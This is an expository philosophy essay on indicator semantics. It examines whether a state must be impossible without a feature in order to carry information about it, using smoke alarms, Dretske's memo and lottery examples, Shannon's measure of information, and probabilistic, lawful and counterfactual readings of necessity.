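# Indicator semantics: must a feature be a necessary condition of the state that carries information about it?

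## Natural signs, sensors and the meaning of "necessary condition"

Indicator semantics is the attempt to explain how a physical state can be about something, starting from how one condition indicates another. Smoke indicates fire, the rings in a stump indicate the tree's age, and the mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature. Philosophers and scientists similarly say that a nerve cell's firing, or a pattern of activity in an artificial neural network, carries information about something else. An influential version of indicator semantics comes from Fred Dretske, whose *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) condenses his 1981 book. On his view, a state carries the information that a feature is present only if the state could not have occurred without that feature. Dretske himself raises the worry that few real indicators meet so strict a standard.

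A smoke alarm in a hallway next to a kitchen sounds when the sofa catches fire, but also when someone burns toast. When it sounds, it might show that there is a fire, or only that there is a fire or some burnt toast. A more cautious answer would be that it shows that smoke particles have reached the sensor, or that a fire is now more likely than it was a minute ago.

Real alarms do behave like this. In *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, a 2024 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the engineer Amy Mensch explains why: "cooking is almost a fire." Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024, *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*) cooked a range of foods in a mock kitchen beneath four alarm models that had passed the current US standard and six older models. The new models as a group were not clearly better at avoiding false alarms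 from cooking.

### What spots mean and what sentences mean

The English philosopher Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, separated two uses of the verb "mean". "Those spots meant measles" uses it in what he called the natural sense. Nobody can say that the spots meant measles and then add that the patient did not have measles, because in this sense "x meant that p" entails p. Grice set beside it the bell on a bus. Three rings mean that the bus is full, yet the bus may have empty seats because the conductor has made a mistake, and the rings mean "the bus is full" all the same. He called this non-natural meaning, and sentences have it too. Somebody means something by the rings, whereas nobody means anything by a rash. (Grice did not claim that every use of "mean" falls tidily on one side or the other.)

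In *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske equates information with natural meaning. If a girl has red spots but no measles, her spots do not mean measles, and they may mean only that she has eaten too many sweets. The sentence "She has the measles", by contrast, has the same meaning whether or not she has them. Natural meaning also does not depend on what anyone decides or notices. English speakers could agree to change the meaning of the word "smoke", but this would not change what smoke itself means.

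An alarm is an awkward case because it has both natural and non-natural meaning. People build it to signal a fire, much as the conductor uses the bell, so the phrase "false alarm" makes sense. (Grice had similar trouble with traffic lights. He was inclined to say that red non-naturally meant that the traffic was to stop, but he found it very unnatural to say that somebody meant this by the light.) But if toast set the alarm off, the sounding did not naturally mean fire, so there are no false alarms in the natural sense.

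By Grice's test, the alarm's sounding means fire only if there is a fire. This rules out that meaning on the night of the burnt toast but leaves it open on the night when the sofa is burning, because the test doesn't make the presence of a fire sufficient for the sounding to mean fire. The necessary-condition account is stricter, so if toast would also have set the alarm off, the sounding does not mean fire even while the sofa burns.

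That step is controversial, but an example of Dretske's makes it attractive. Eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job and send their employer a memo with the loser's name. Barbara is in delicate health, so they agree to write "Herman" if the lot falls on her. The lot actually falls on Herman, and they write "Herman". The memo is true, and Herman's name is on it because he lost. But given a memo with Herman's name, the probability that he lost is only 1/2, and Dretske concludes that the employer could not learn from the memo alone who had lost. This seems right at even odds. It is less obviously right if the employees would have switched the names once in a thousand draws, and much of the later argument is about such cases.

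### State, feature and content

Talk of what a sign "means" tends to blur the distinctions between state, feature and content. The *state* (*r*) is the thing whose informational content is in question, such as one sounding of an alarm, one thermometer reading or one burst of firing. The *feature* (*F*) is the condition in the world that the state may carry information about, such as there being a fire in the house. The *content* is what someone ascribes to the state, such as *that* there is a fire in the house. The state can occur without the feature, and people can ascribe the content wrongly.

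Features belong to particular things. Suppose a thermometer reads 72°F in a room at that temperature, and a neighbor's room is also at 72°F. Dretske points out that the reading carries information about the first room only, because the thermometer would not have read 72°F unless its own room had been at that temperature. The temperature of the neighbor's room does not affect the reading.

A state also carries more than one piece of natural information. Whatever carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. So asking for *the* content of an indicator is a little misleading. A belief or a sentence, by contrast, seems to have a particular content, which may be false. A theory of representation has to explain how to get from many true contents to one that can be false.

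### What the word "necessary" rules out

"*F* is necessary for *r*" says that *r* never occurs without *F*. It is easy to get the direction wrong. The textbook rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) explains it, is that B is necessary for A exactly when A is sufficient for B. If being an elephant suffices for having a trunk, then having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. By the same rule, to call fire a necessary condition of the sounding is to call the sounding a sufficient condition of fire:

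$$r \rightarrow F, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \neg F \rightarrow \neg r$$

An alarm and a house can combine in four ways, and the necessary-condition account objects to one of them.

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | Correct alarm: allowed | False positive (burnt toast): **forbidden** |
| **Alarm silent** | Miss: allowed | Correct silence: allowed |

A signal can carry information about a state even if it often fails to occur when the state does, though this may seem odd. An alarm that went off only when a room was ablaze would be a terrible alarm because it would miss most fires. But there would be a fire every time it sounded, so its sounding would still carry the information that there was one.

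The converse demand, *F* → *r*, is that every fire produce a sounding. It rules out missed fires but allows false alarms, such as those caused by toast. A siren that sounds constantly satisfies it but shows nothing about fires. (An alarm with its battery removed satisfies *r* → *F*, but then there is no sounding to carry any information.) An alarm can meet one standard and fail badly by the other. Over ten years, for example, an alarm might sound at both of a household's fires and at 38 cooking mishaps. It would have missed no fires, but only 2 of its 40 soundings, or 5%, would have come with one. "It sounds whenever there is a fire" is easy to confuse with "there is a fire whenever it sounds", and only the latter matters to the necessary-condition account.

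Engineers have to care about both missed fires and false alarms. The US standard for smoke alarms, UL 217, now includes tests with flaming and smoldering polyurethane foam to identify alarms that miss fires. According to NIST, the panel behind the standard worried that these tests would make alarms too sensitive, so it added a test for false positives. A laboratory broils two hamburger patties ten feet from the alarm, which must stay silent to pass. Mensch and colleagues think this test limits oversensitivity but may not be enough to prevent nuisance alarms from every kind of cooking.

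The word "sufficient" can also mislead, because it may suggest that the alarm caused the fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two stories that could lie behind the remark "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." In one, Lambert's lively contributions make seminars good, so his presence is the reason *why* the seminar was good. In the other, he sits quietly but almost always picks good seminars, so his presence is a reason for *thinking* that the seminar was good. An indicator is like the second Lambert. The alarm's sounding is a reason for thinking that there is a fire, and if either explains the other, the fire explains the sounding.

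Read as a truth-function, "if *r*, then *F*" is false only when *r* is true and *F* is false. As the same entry notes, every truth is then a necessary condition of every statement. The sun's being made of gas would be a necessary condition of the alarm's sounding, but nobody wants to say that the alarm carries information about the sun. Luck causes similar trouble. An alarm might never give a false positive only because the household never made toast. In Dretske's example, one phone happens to ring whenever somebody dials a certain other number, but the ring carries no information about that dialing if the match is mere coincidence. The account therefore requires that the state *could not* occur without the feature, and a lack of false positives so far is not enough to show this. Philosophers disagree about whether probabilities, laws of nature or counterfactual conditionals should give the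 sense of "could not".

### Causes and necessary conditions

Even if the sounding shows a fire because the fire caused it, the fire need not have been necessary for the sounding. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, showed the difference between causing something and being necessary for it with the example of a house fire that investigators trace to a short-circuit. They know that the short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started the fire. They also know that it was not sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby or with a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie suggests they mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire, though other sets would have been too. He called such a part an *inus* condition, from the initials of "insufficient",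 "necessary", "unnecessary" and "sufficient".

The hallway alarm fits the pattern. In a simplified version of its workings,

$$r \leftrightarrow (F \wedge X) \vee Y$$

where *X* is everything a fire needs in order to set the alarm off (a charged battery, smoke that reaches the sensor) and *Y* is burnt toast in the presence of a working alarm. A fire without *X* gives a miss, and *Y* without a fire gives a false positive. The fire can perfectly well have caused tonight's sounding while both kinds of error remain possible. "The fire caused it" is therefore a weaker claim than "it could not have occurred without a fire."

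Mackie also had a stronger notion, that of a cause as something necessary *in the circumstances*. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* defines it this way: two distinct events both occur, and in the circumstances, the second would not have occurred if the first had not. Suppose that the sofa burns on a night when the kitchen is empty. Then the fire was necessary in the circumstances for the alarm to sound. If the empty kitchen is held fixed, the alarm could not have sounded without a fire, and the necessary-condition account allows that the sounding carries the information that there is a fire. If burnt toast remains a possibility that the sounding has to exclude, the account implies that it does not carry this information. The alarm and the fire are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on which alternatives count, and the account needs a principle for choosing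 them.

A feature can also be a necessary condition, in the informational sense, of a state it does not cause. A falling barometer may indicate a storm that has not arrived yet and so cannot have moved the needle. Dretske says the barometer depends on present meteorological conditions and, through them, on the impending weather. If that link were strict, the storm would be a necessary condition of the reading without helping to produce it.

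Conditions that really are needed to produce the state also raise a puzzle. A battery-powered alarm cannot sound without a charged battery, so, read literally, the account implies that its sounding carries the information that the battery has charge. People rely on this when they press the test button. When they ask about fires, they treat the battery as a *channel condition*, a background fact to hold fixed while asking what the state carries information about.

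### Why the choice matters

If the necessary-condition account is right, and burnt toast counts as a relevant alternative, then many smoke alarms near kitchens never carry the information that there is a fire. At most, their sounding carries the information that there is a fire or some cooking smoke. That seems harsh for such a successful device. NIST reports that deaths from home fires halved between 1975 and 2000, while the share of US homes with alarms rose from under 10% to over 95%. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, defends a looser view, on which signals such as animals' alarm calls carry natural information by changing the probabilities of states of affairs, relative to background data. Household alarms easily meet that condition. Their usefulness does not refute the stricter account, though, because learning that there is a fire or some burnt toast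 is already an excellent reason to go and look. False positives still do harm, because people who get repeated nuisance alarms tend to disable the device, which then can't detect any fire.

For perception, the issue is whether the perceiver gains knowledge. Dretske describes a meter that is perfectly reliable for values of some quantity Q below 100 and erratic above 100. The meter reads 84, and it would not read 84 unless Q were 84. Dretske reports that philosophers disagree about whether a user who trusts the meter and is unaware of the defect learns the value of Q. Part of the difficulty is deciding which readings to count. There are no false positives if *r* is the particular reading "84", but there are many if we count every reading the user would have trusted.

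The question matters most for internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses a state in the head, perhaps the firing of some set of neurons, that occurs when its owner sees a dog. A fox in poor light, a dose of LSD or a well-placed microelectrode may also trigger it. An experimenter who shows an animal a hundred dogs and records firing every time has found no misses, but to test for false positives she must also show it other things, such as foxes. If a fox triggers the firing too, then by the strict standard the firing does not carry the information that a dog is present. Yet a person who mistakes a fox for a dog has a false thought about a dog, and natural meaning is never false. A theory that builds thought out of natural information must therefore either forbid false positives and find the source of error elsewhere, or permit them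 and explain why the state is about dogs and not about dogs-or-foxes.

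## The necessary-condition account and the arguments for it

Dretske ruled out false positives well before he had a theory of information. *Seeing and Knowing* (1969) makes their absence a condition on visual knowledge, and "Conclusive Reasons" (1971) extends the requirement to evidence of every kind. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he turned the requirement into a probabilistic definition of what a state carries information about.

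### Looks and reasons

*Seeing and Knowing* focuses on what it takes to see *that* something is so, which requires more than seeing the thing. A baby or a dog can see the sun without having any particular belief about it. In *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge*, Nola (1986) lists Dretske's conditions for seeing that an object is *A*. The object must be *A*, the person must see it, and she must take it to be *A*. Conditions must also be such that the object would not look to her as it now does unless it were *A*, and she must believe this about the conditions.

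Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Dretske & McDowell on perceptual knowledge, conclusive reasons, and epistemological disjunctivism*, retell one of the book's examples. Dretske picks up a Zippo lighter with the initials "F.D." on its side and announces that it is his. If Francis Donovan is also present and owns a Zippo with the same initials, Dretske does not know that the lighter is his, even if it is, because Donovan's would have looked the same to him.

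People often look at one thing to find out about another. A driver sees that the tank is empty by seeing that the fuel gauge's needle is at zero. On the version of Dretske's analysis that Nola adopts, the driver sees this about the tank only if the belief about the needle is, in the circumstances, a sufficient ground for claiming to know that the tank is empty, and the driver believes that it is. A passenger who can read the dial but doesn't connect it with the tank sees only that the needle is at zero.

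In "Conclusive Reasons" Dretske dropped the restriction to how things look. He argued that if someone knows that *P* simply on the basis of a reason *R*, then *R* would not be the case unless *P* were the case. In a passage reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Fred Dretske*, he explains that this rules out *R* being the case while *P* is false, so anyone who has *R* can deny that *P* is false. They can also deny that *P* *might* be false, which merely strong evidence would not allow.

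Graham and Pedersen show that Dretske counted *R* as a conclusive reason for *P* if *R* without *P* is impossible given the laws of nature and the particular circumstances. This is a milder requirement than the proof that the word "conclusive" suggests. A working fuel gauge therefore gives a driver a conclusive reason to believe that there is fuel in the tank, even though gauges can break.

Dretske's requirement is also stronger than a causal one. Alvin Goldman had proposed a causal theory of knowledge, which requires a suitable causal connection between a belief and the fact. Dretske replied with an example in which someone finds lava around mountain M and concludes that M erupted. M's eruption did put the lava there, but if M had not erupted, a nearby mountain N would have erupted and left lava in the same places. Dretske denies that this person knows that M erupted, despite the causal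 connection, because the lava would have been there anyway. M's eruption is like the short-circuit in Mackie's burning house, which caused the fire without being necessary for it.

### The 1981 definition

By 1981 Dretske had recast the requirement with ideas from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which measures how far events at one place depend statistically on events at another. A state *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

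$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

Here *r* is a particular reading or firing, which Dretske calls a "signal", and *s* is the thing it carries information about, such as a fuel tank. "*s* is *F*" describes the feature, such as the tank's having fuel in it, and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at *s*.

The demand for a probability of 1 is the necessary-condition account in the language of probability. If *r* sometimes occurs when *s* is not *F*, the probability of *F* given *r* is less than 1. The probability of *r* given *F* does not appear in the definition at all, so misses do no harm. (Philosophers dispute how a probability of 1 relates to the "would not" of the earlier works.)

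Because *k* stands for what the receiver already knows, the information a signal carries is relative to the receiver, though Dretske regards this as a minor concession to the way people talk. In his example, a chess player learns that her opponent's knight is not on KB-3. If she already knows that the only other square it could be on is KB-5, the news carries the information that it is on KB-5. A spectator who doesn't know this learns only that the knight is not on KB-3.

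The condition that *F* have a probability below 1 given *k* alone prevents states from carrying information that *k* already makes certain. If the player already knows that the knight is still on the board, no further message carries that information to her. Without this condition, every state would carry the information that 2 + 2 = 4, since that has a probability of 1 whatever happens.

### Eight employees and three bits

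Dretske's story of the eight employees and their memo illustrates the measure of information he took from Shannon. The unit is the bit, and an event generates more bits the more possibilities it eliminates. When one of *n* equally likely things happens, it generates $\log_2 n$ bits. A draw among eight employees therefore generates $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, one for each halving needed to reduce eight candidates to one, and a draw among sixteen would generate 4.

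If the chances are unequal, an event with probability *p* generates $\log_2 (1/p)$ bits. In *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, Adams imagines ten applicants for a job, nine of them from inside the company. The choice of the outsider generates about 3.3 bits. The choice of an insider generates only about 0.15 bits, because it was likely.

What reaches the employer is the 3 bits minus the *equivocation*, a measure of how uncertain the outcome of the draw remains once the memo is on the desk:

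$$E(r) = -\sum_i P(s_i \mid r)\,\log_2 P(s_i \mid r)$$

The $s_i$ are the eight possible outcomes. If the employees always name the loser, a memo with Herman's name gives Herman a probability of 1 and everyone else a probability of 0. The equivocation is then 0, and all 3 bits arrive. If the messenger instead loses the memo, can't remember the name and writes one down at random, each employee still has a probability of 1/8. The equivocation is then 3 bits and no information arrives, even if the messenger happens to write "Herman" when Herman lost.

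Now let the employees protect Barbara by writing "Herman" whenever the lot falls on her. Given a memo with Herman's name, he and Barbara each have a probability of 1/2, and

$$E(\text{"Herman"}) = -\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

This memo therefore carries 3 − 1 = 2 bits. A memo with any of the other six names identifies the loser with certainty and still carries 3 bits. Since Herman's name appears on the memo in two draws out of eight, the average equivocation is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 bits, and the average amount transmitted falls from 3 bits to 2.75.

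The memo carries two bits of information because it reduces eight candidates to two. It carries the information that the lot fell on Herman or Barbara, which had a probability of 1/4 beforehand and has a probability of 1 given the memo. It does not carry the information that the lot fell on Herman, because when the employees protect Barbara, a memo with his name could have arrived even if he had not lost. If they were scrupulous, such a memo could have arrived only if he had lost. The sentence in the memo is the same in both cases and may be true in both.

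| Name on the memo | Probability that Herman lost, given his name | Bits in a "Herman" memo | Average bits per memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the loser's | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One picked at random | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Herman" whenever Barbara loses | 1/2 | 2 | 2.75 |
| "Herman" once in 1,000 times that Barbara loses | 1000/1001 | 2.99 | 2.999 |

Averages matter to an engineer who designs a channel, but less to someone reading a single memo. Suppose that the employees always protect Barbara, Nancy loses the draw, and a memo arrives with Nancy's name. It could not have arrived unless she had lost. Yet the channel carries an average of 2.75 bits, less than the 3 bits that the draw generated, so on a theory that used averages, the memo would not carry the information that Nancy lost. Dretske concluded in 1981 that the relevant quantity is the equivocation of the particular memo. He later called this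 a choice point, because some philosophers hold that nobody gains knowledge by trusting a channel that would have misled them in other cases.

The number of bits a state carries does not determine its content. If the employees always swapped Herman's name with Nancy's, a memo with Herman's name would still carry 3 bits, but it would carry the information that *Nancy* lost, and the sentence on it would be false. A count of bits can show only that a state carries too little information to have a given content. As Adams explains, a state that carries the information that someone won an election must carry at least as much information as that person's winning generated. To find out whether it carries *that* information, one has to look at the probability of the particular feature, which the 1981 definition uses.

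### Why the probability must be 1

In the last row of the table, the employees almost never protect Barbara, so a memo with Herman's name is right 1,000 times out of 1,001. On the 1981 definition, it still does not carry the information that he lost. Dretske gives three arguments for requiring a probability of 1.

One argument concerns conjunctions. If a probability of .9 were enough, a state could carry the information that *s* is *F* (probability .91) and the information that *s* is *G* (also .91) without carrying the information that *s* is both, because the probability of both might be below .9. If *F* and *G* are independent given the state, that probability is .91 × .91, or about .83. Dretske finds this unacceptable, and the problem does not depend on his choice of figures. With a threshold of .99, and independent features that each have a probability of .999, a state could carry the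 information that any ten of them are present together but not that any eleven are.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary published alongside Dretske's Précis, Suppes replies that this is how probability behaves. People are often more skeptical of a conclusion when it depends on more kinds of evidence, and rightly so. He is correct about probability, but it isn't obvious that his point carries over to information in the all-or-nothing sense, in which a traveler either has the information that the train leaves at six or lacks it.

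Suppose that a true proposition counts as information if its probability is at least .9999, and that exactly one of the million tickets in a fair lottery will win. Before the draw, the rules of the lottery then carry, for each of the 999,999 losing tickets, the information that it will lose. Together these truths identify the winner. Nobody can work out the winner from the rules, so a defender of the threshold must take the coherent but unattractive position that someone could have every one of these pieces of information without having the information that they are all true.

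Dretske's 1971 formula works less well for conjunctions than his 1981 definition does. McBride (2017), in *Conclusive Reasons*, adapts an example from John Hawthorne. Consider a person with a headache, and the proposition that she has a headache and all her limbs. If this were false, the most likely reason would be that she had no headache, since she could more easily lack a headache than a limb. So she would not have the headache unless the proposition were true, and by the 1971 formula her headache is a conclusive reason to believe it. But a headache is no reason to believe that one has all one's limbs. McBride repairs the formula by requiring that a reason for a conjunction be conclusive for each conjunct separately. The 1981 definition needs no such repair because it requires a probability of 1, and, given a state, "*F* and *G*" has a probability of 1 exactly when *F* and *G* each do.

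The argument from transitivity rests on what Dretske calls the *xerox principle*: if *C* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *A*, then *C* carries the information that *A*. A perfect photocopy of a perfect photocopy keeps everything on the original, and Dretske thinks information could not flow without transitivity. Requiring a probability of 1 guarantees it, because if *C* cannot occur without *B*, nor *B* without *A*, then *C* cannot occur without *A*. If the threshold were .9, the probabilities of *B* given *C* and of *A* given *B* could both be .91 while the probability of *A* given *C* was below .9. *C* would then carry the information that *B*, and *B* the information that *A*, but *C* would not carry the information that *A*.

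Suppes describes this as a decay of information, which he expects in the real world, because people make mistakes when copying and others plan for it. This seems right as a description of copying, but it is hard to reconcile with a threshold. Suppose each copy is faithful to the one before it with a probability of .99, and mistakes never cancel out. The probability that a copy matches the original is then above a threshold of .9 for the tenth copy in a chain and below it for the eleventh, even though the eleventh copyist was as careful as the rest.

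Dretske's figures are also compatible with something much worse than decay. Suppose that 91% of a smoke alarm's soundings come with a fire and the rest with burnt toast. The cook shouts "Sorry!" only when he has burnt the toast and nothing else is on fire, and on 91% of those occasions the alarm is sounding. By the .9 standard, the shout carries the information that the alarm is sounding, and the sounding carries the information that there is a fire. But there is never a fire when the cook shouts. A threshold account would have to give up transitivity or restrict it to chains in which each link depends only on the one before. (An account on which information comes in degrees has an easier time, since it can simply allow that the shout makes a fire less likely.)

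Finally, Dretske argues that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary if information is to keep its tie to knowledge. Take a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Someone draws a ball without looking and believes, correctly, that it is red. She does not know this just from the mixture in the bag, so Dretske sees no reason to suppose that she has the information. Raising the probability doesn't seem to change this. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, a ticket-holder who expects to lose is almost certainly right, but she does not know before the draw that she will lose.

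It is less clear that the ticket-holder lacks knowledge because her probability of losing is below 1. After the draw, a newspaper prints the winning number, and most people would say that its readers now know which ticket won. But newspapers sometimes misprint numbers. If this one does so once in ten thousand times, the readers' belief about the winner is less probable than the ticket-holder's belief that she would lose, even though only the readers' belief passes for knowledge.

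Dretske can answer that a newspaper in good order is part of the background, so possible misprints do not count. He says much the same about measuring instruments, whose springs might always break. But then the probability of 1 depends on a decision about which errors to count, and Dretske admits that this decision has "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element". The arbitrariness now lies in that decision, since somebody still has to decide whether the employer may ignore a favor that the employees do Barbara once in a thousand times.

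### Truth and knowledge

On Dretske's 1981 definition, no state can carry false information. If *r* occurs while *s* is not *F*, then *r* did not give *F* a probability of 1. (With infinitely many possible outcomes, something with a probability of 0 can still happen, but Dretske separately requires that *s* be *F*.) He says false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Computer scientists often use the word more loosely, so that "Paris is the capital of Italy" counts as information once it is in a database. Dretske allows that this may be harmless for some purposes, but not in a theory of knowledge.

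He had wanted this result since "Conclusive Reasons". On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief, and the justification can be of a kind that could also have supported a falsehood. Two people might then have equally good evidence, but only one would know, merely because that person's belief happened to be true. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can also be true only by luck, as when someone has good evidence for a falsehood and deduces a truth from it.

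Dretske's remedy, as Graham and Pedersen explain, was to drop truth as a separate condition. On his account, to know that *P* is to believe it on conclusive reasons, and nobody can have a conclusive reason for a falsehood. Adding a truth requirement to a threshold of .94 would reintroduce luck. If two people drew from the bag without looking, and one got a red ball and the other a white ball, they would have the same evidence. But only the first would have the information that her ball was red.

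By 1981 Dretske defined perceptual knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information. Suppose a friend has agreed to give three quick knocks, pause, and give three more. If that pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, and nobody else would knock that way, you know it. If any knock would have made you believe it, and someone else could have been at the door, you don't know it, even though your friend used the agreed pattern.

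The belief need not itself be a good indicator. Dretske describes a gullible person who will believe almost anything, including that there are three elephants in your backyard. When he goes and sees three elephants there, he knows that they are there. He could easily have had the belief without any elephants, but this time it was caused by a visual signal that, in the circumstances, could not have occurred without them. The ban on false positives therefore applies to the signal that produces the belief, not to the belief itself.

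### Nested information

If Herman tells you that he won't come to your party, his words mean only that, but his saying them may also carry the information that he can speak English or that he doesn't like you. In Dretske's terms, one piece of information is *nested* in another when whatever carries the second also carries the first. Sometimes the link is logical, as when a signal that carries the information that a shape is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Sometimes the link depends on a mechanism, in line with the xerox principle. A sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound carries that information too.

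The memo example has the same structure. When the employees always name the loser, Herman's name on the memo carries the information that Herman lost (3 bits). It also carries the information that Herman or Barbara lost (2 bits) and that Barbara did not lose (about 0.19 bits). Once the employees start to protect Barbara, the name still carries the information that one of the two lost, but it carries neither the information that Herman lost nor the information that Barbara did not.

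If all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic, a neural state there can carry the information that an object is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic, because only an accident connects the two. But if a law ensures that whatever has one feature also has another, information about the second is nested in information about the first. Any state that carries the information that a liquid is water therefore also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. Yet a child can believe that there is water in a glass without having any belief about oxygen, so the child's belief is more selective than the information that gave rise to it.

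## Three readings of the necessity: probability, law and counterfactual

"The state would not have occurred without the feature" could mean that the probability of the feature given the state is 1. It could mean that a law of nature rules out the state when the feature is absent. Or it could be an ordinary counterfactual about what would have happened if the feature had been absent. Dretske relied on the counterfactual in 1971, then replaced it in his 1981 book with a probability, which he explained in terms of laws. The three readings give the same result for a working fuel gauge in an ordinary car, which may be why it is easy to switch between them without noticing. They give different results for coincidences, for alarms that are right tonight but wrong on other nights, and for devices with a backup.

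### Probabilities and coincidences

In an example from the 1981 book, all of Herman's children happen to have the measles, and Alice is one of his children. Measles is contagious, so it helps to imagine that the children live in different cities. If this really is a coincidence, Alice's being Herman's child surely does not carry the information that she has the measles, and someone who finds out who her father is learns nothing about her health.

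If probabilities are frequencies, the 1981 definition gives the wrong answer here. Suppose Herman has four children, all with measles, and 5% of children in the country have it. Then the frequency of measles is 1 among Herman's children and .05 among children in general. Both clauses of the definition hold, so Alice's parentage carries the information that she is ill. Such coincidences are not very rare. If each child independently has a 5% chance of being ill, the probability that all four children in a family are ill is .05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. A country with a million such families should have about six in which this happens.

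The definition therefore needs a kind of probability that coincidences do not affect. Given only that Alice is Herman's child, her chance of having the measles is still about .05, whatever has happened to her brothers and sisters. *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* warns that the condition must leave out the fact that Alice has the measles. Given that fact, the probability that she has them is 1, but Dretske is asking for the probability given that she is Herman's child.

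It is harder to say what kind of probability this is. Degrees of belief would make information depend on somebody's opinions, and Dretske wanted information to exist even if nobody had any opinions. An alternative is physical chance, or "propensity", the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. But a house fire starts before the alarm sounds, so it is odd to speak of the sounding's tendency to produce the fire. Paul Humphreys raised this problem for propensities in general in 1985. Barry Loewer had argued in 1983 that none of the standard interpretations of probability suits Dretske's purposes.

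The strictness of the definition helps with the problem about time. As long as the sounding and the absence of a fire each have some chance of happening,

$$P(F \mid r) = 1 \iff P(r \wedge \neg F) = 0 \iff P(r \mid \neg F) = 0$$

The last of these is the chance that a house without a fire will set off the alarm. It runs from earlier to later, as chances normally do, and does not depend on how common fires are. With a threshold of .99 the trick would fail, because the probability of a fire given a sounding would then depend on the rate of fires as well as on the alarm. This is a reason to require a probability of 1 that is independent of Dretske's own arguments about conjunction and the xerox principle.

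An event with probability 0 can still be possible. Suppose a dart lands at a random point on a board, and a lamp lights exactly when the dart lands in the left half or at one particular point in the right half. A single point has probability 0, so when the lamp is lit, the probability that the dart is in the left half rises from 1/2 to 1. By the 1981 definition, the lit lamp carries the information that the dart is in the left half (assuming that it is). Yet the lamp could have lit with the dart in the right half. Real signals are never this idealized, so the example matters only if probability is supposed to express what "could not" means.

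### Laws

Scarantino reports that Dretske eventually explained the probability of 1 as a lawful regularity between the two types of event, which prevents *r* from occurring when *s* is not *F*. This handles the Alice example, since no law connects being Herman's child with having the measles. Dretske treats the matching counterfactuals as a symptom of the law. If a thermometer would not have read 72°F in a colder room, that is evidence of a lawful connection between the thermometer and the room.

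Scarantino objects that this is a new definition, not an interpretation of the old one, because it leaves out the receiver's knowledge. The objection seems right. When the chess player learns that the knight is not on KB-3 and works out that it is on KB-5, she relies on knowing that it could not be on any other square, since no law of nature puts it on KB-5.

He also complains that requiring a law makes a very strict standard even stricter. The correlation must be both perfect and lawful, and on a common view laws hold everywhere and mention no particular individuals. Few everyday signals could meet that standard. Suppose that only the cleaners have keys to an office building after nine in the evening. A lighted window at ten then seems to show that the cleaners are in, but no law of nature prevents anyone else from having a key. By 1988 Dretske required only that some condition, "lawful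 or otherwise", explain why the correlation persists, and the arrangement about the keys would do. Herman's children still fail this test, because nothing explains why they should go on being ill together. But the correlation must still be perfect, so it can fail if even one other person has a key.

The move to laws also changes how much Dretske's theory depends on Shannon's. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* argues that if signal and fact need only be perfectly correlated, concepts from information theory play no genuine role in the account, and that the link was illusory even in 1981. This seems a little harsh, since the bits do measure how much a memo narrows down the candidates. But the perfect correlation, not the number of bits, always determined which candidate a memo was about.

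The remaining claim is about possibilities, so we can state it in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates the probabilistic definition into this logic. In the simplest translation of this kind, we fix a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. A state carries the information that *F* if *F* holds in every world in the set where the state occurs. For the law reading, the set contains the worlds that obey the actual laws and share whatever background we hold fixed. Choosing that background is a further problem, but once we have chosen it, we use the same set for every signal.

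### Cohen and Meskin's counterfactuals

In 2006, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed defining information with a counterfactual, without laws or probabilities. Their definition, quoted in *Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information*, amounts to the claim that a state carries information about a feature if and only if it is non-vacuously true that the state would not have occurred had the feature been absent. Both events must actually have happened, so this kind of information, like Dretske's, can't be false.

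The usual way to evaluate such conditionals comes from David Lewis. As Schwarz states it in *Unspecific antecedents*, "if A were so, C would be so" is true just in case C is true at all the A-worlds that are most similar, in certain respects, to the actual world. So we look only at the worlds without a fire that differ from ours as little as the absence of a fire allows. If there are no A-worlds, the conditional is vacuously true, and the word "non-vacuously" excludes these cases.

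Cohen and Meskin claim two main advantages for their definition. It contains no conditional probabilities, so they need not explain what the probability of an earlier fire given a later sounding could be. It also doesn't mention what the receiver knows. A definition that did would be awkward for anyone who, like Dretske, wants to explain knowledge in terms of information. Dretske replied that the receiver's knowledge came from earlier information, which depended on still earlier knowledge, and so on back to a signal that depended on no prior knowledge. Scarantino says that, as far as he knows, nobody has spelled out how this would work.

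The counterfactual reading is also less strict. Suppose that tonight, in the household where only 2 of the alarm's 40 soundings came with a fire, the sofa is burning and the kitchen is empty. In the most similar worlds without a fire, the kitchen is still empty and the alarm is silent. So tonight's sounding carries the information that there is a fire, even though the probability of a fire given a sounding is only .05 over the ten years. Cohen and Meskin regard this result as an advantage. Dretske would say that a signal that leaves some doubt about the source has not conveyed the whole message.

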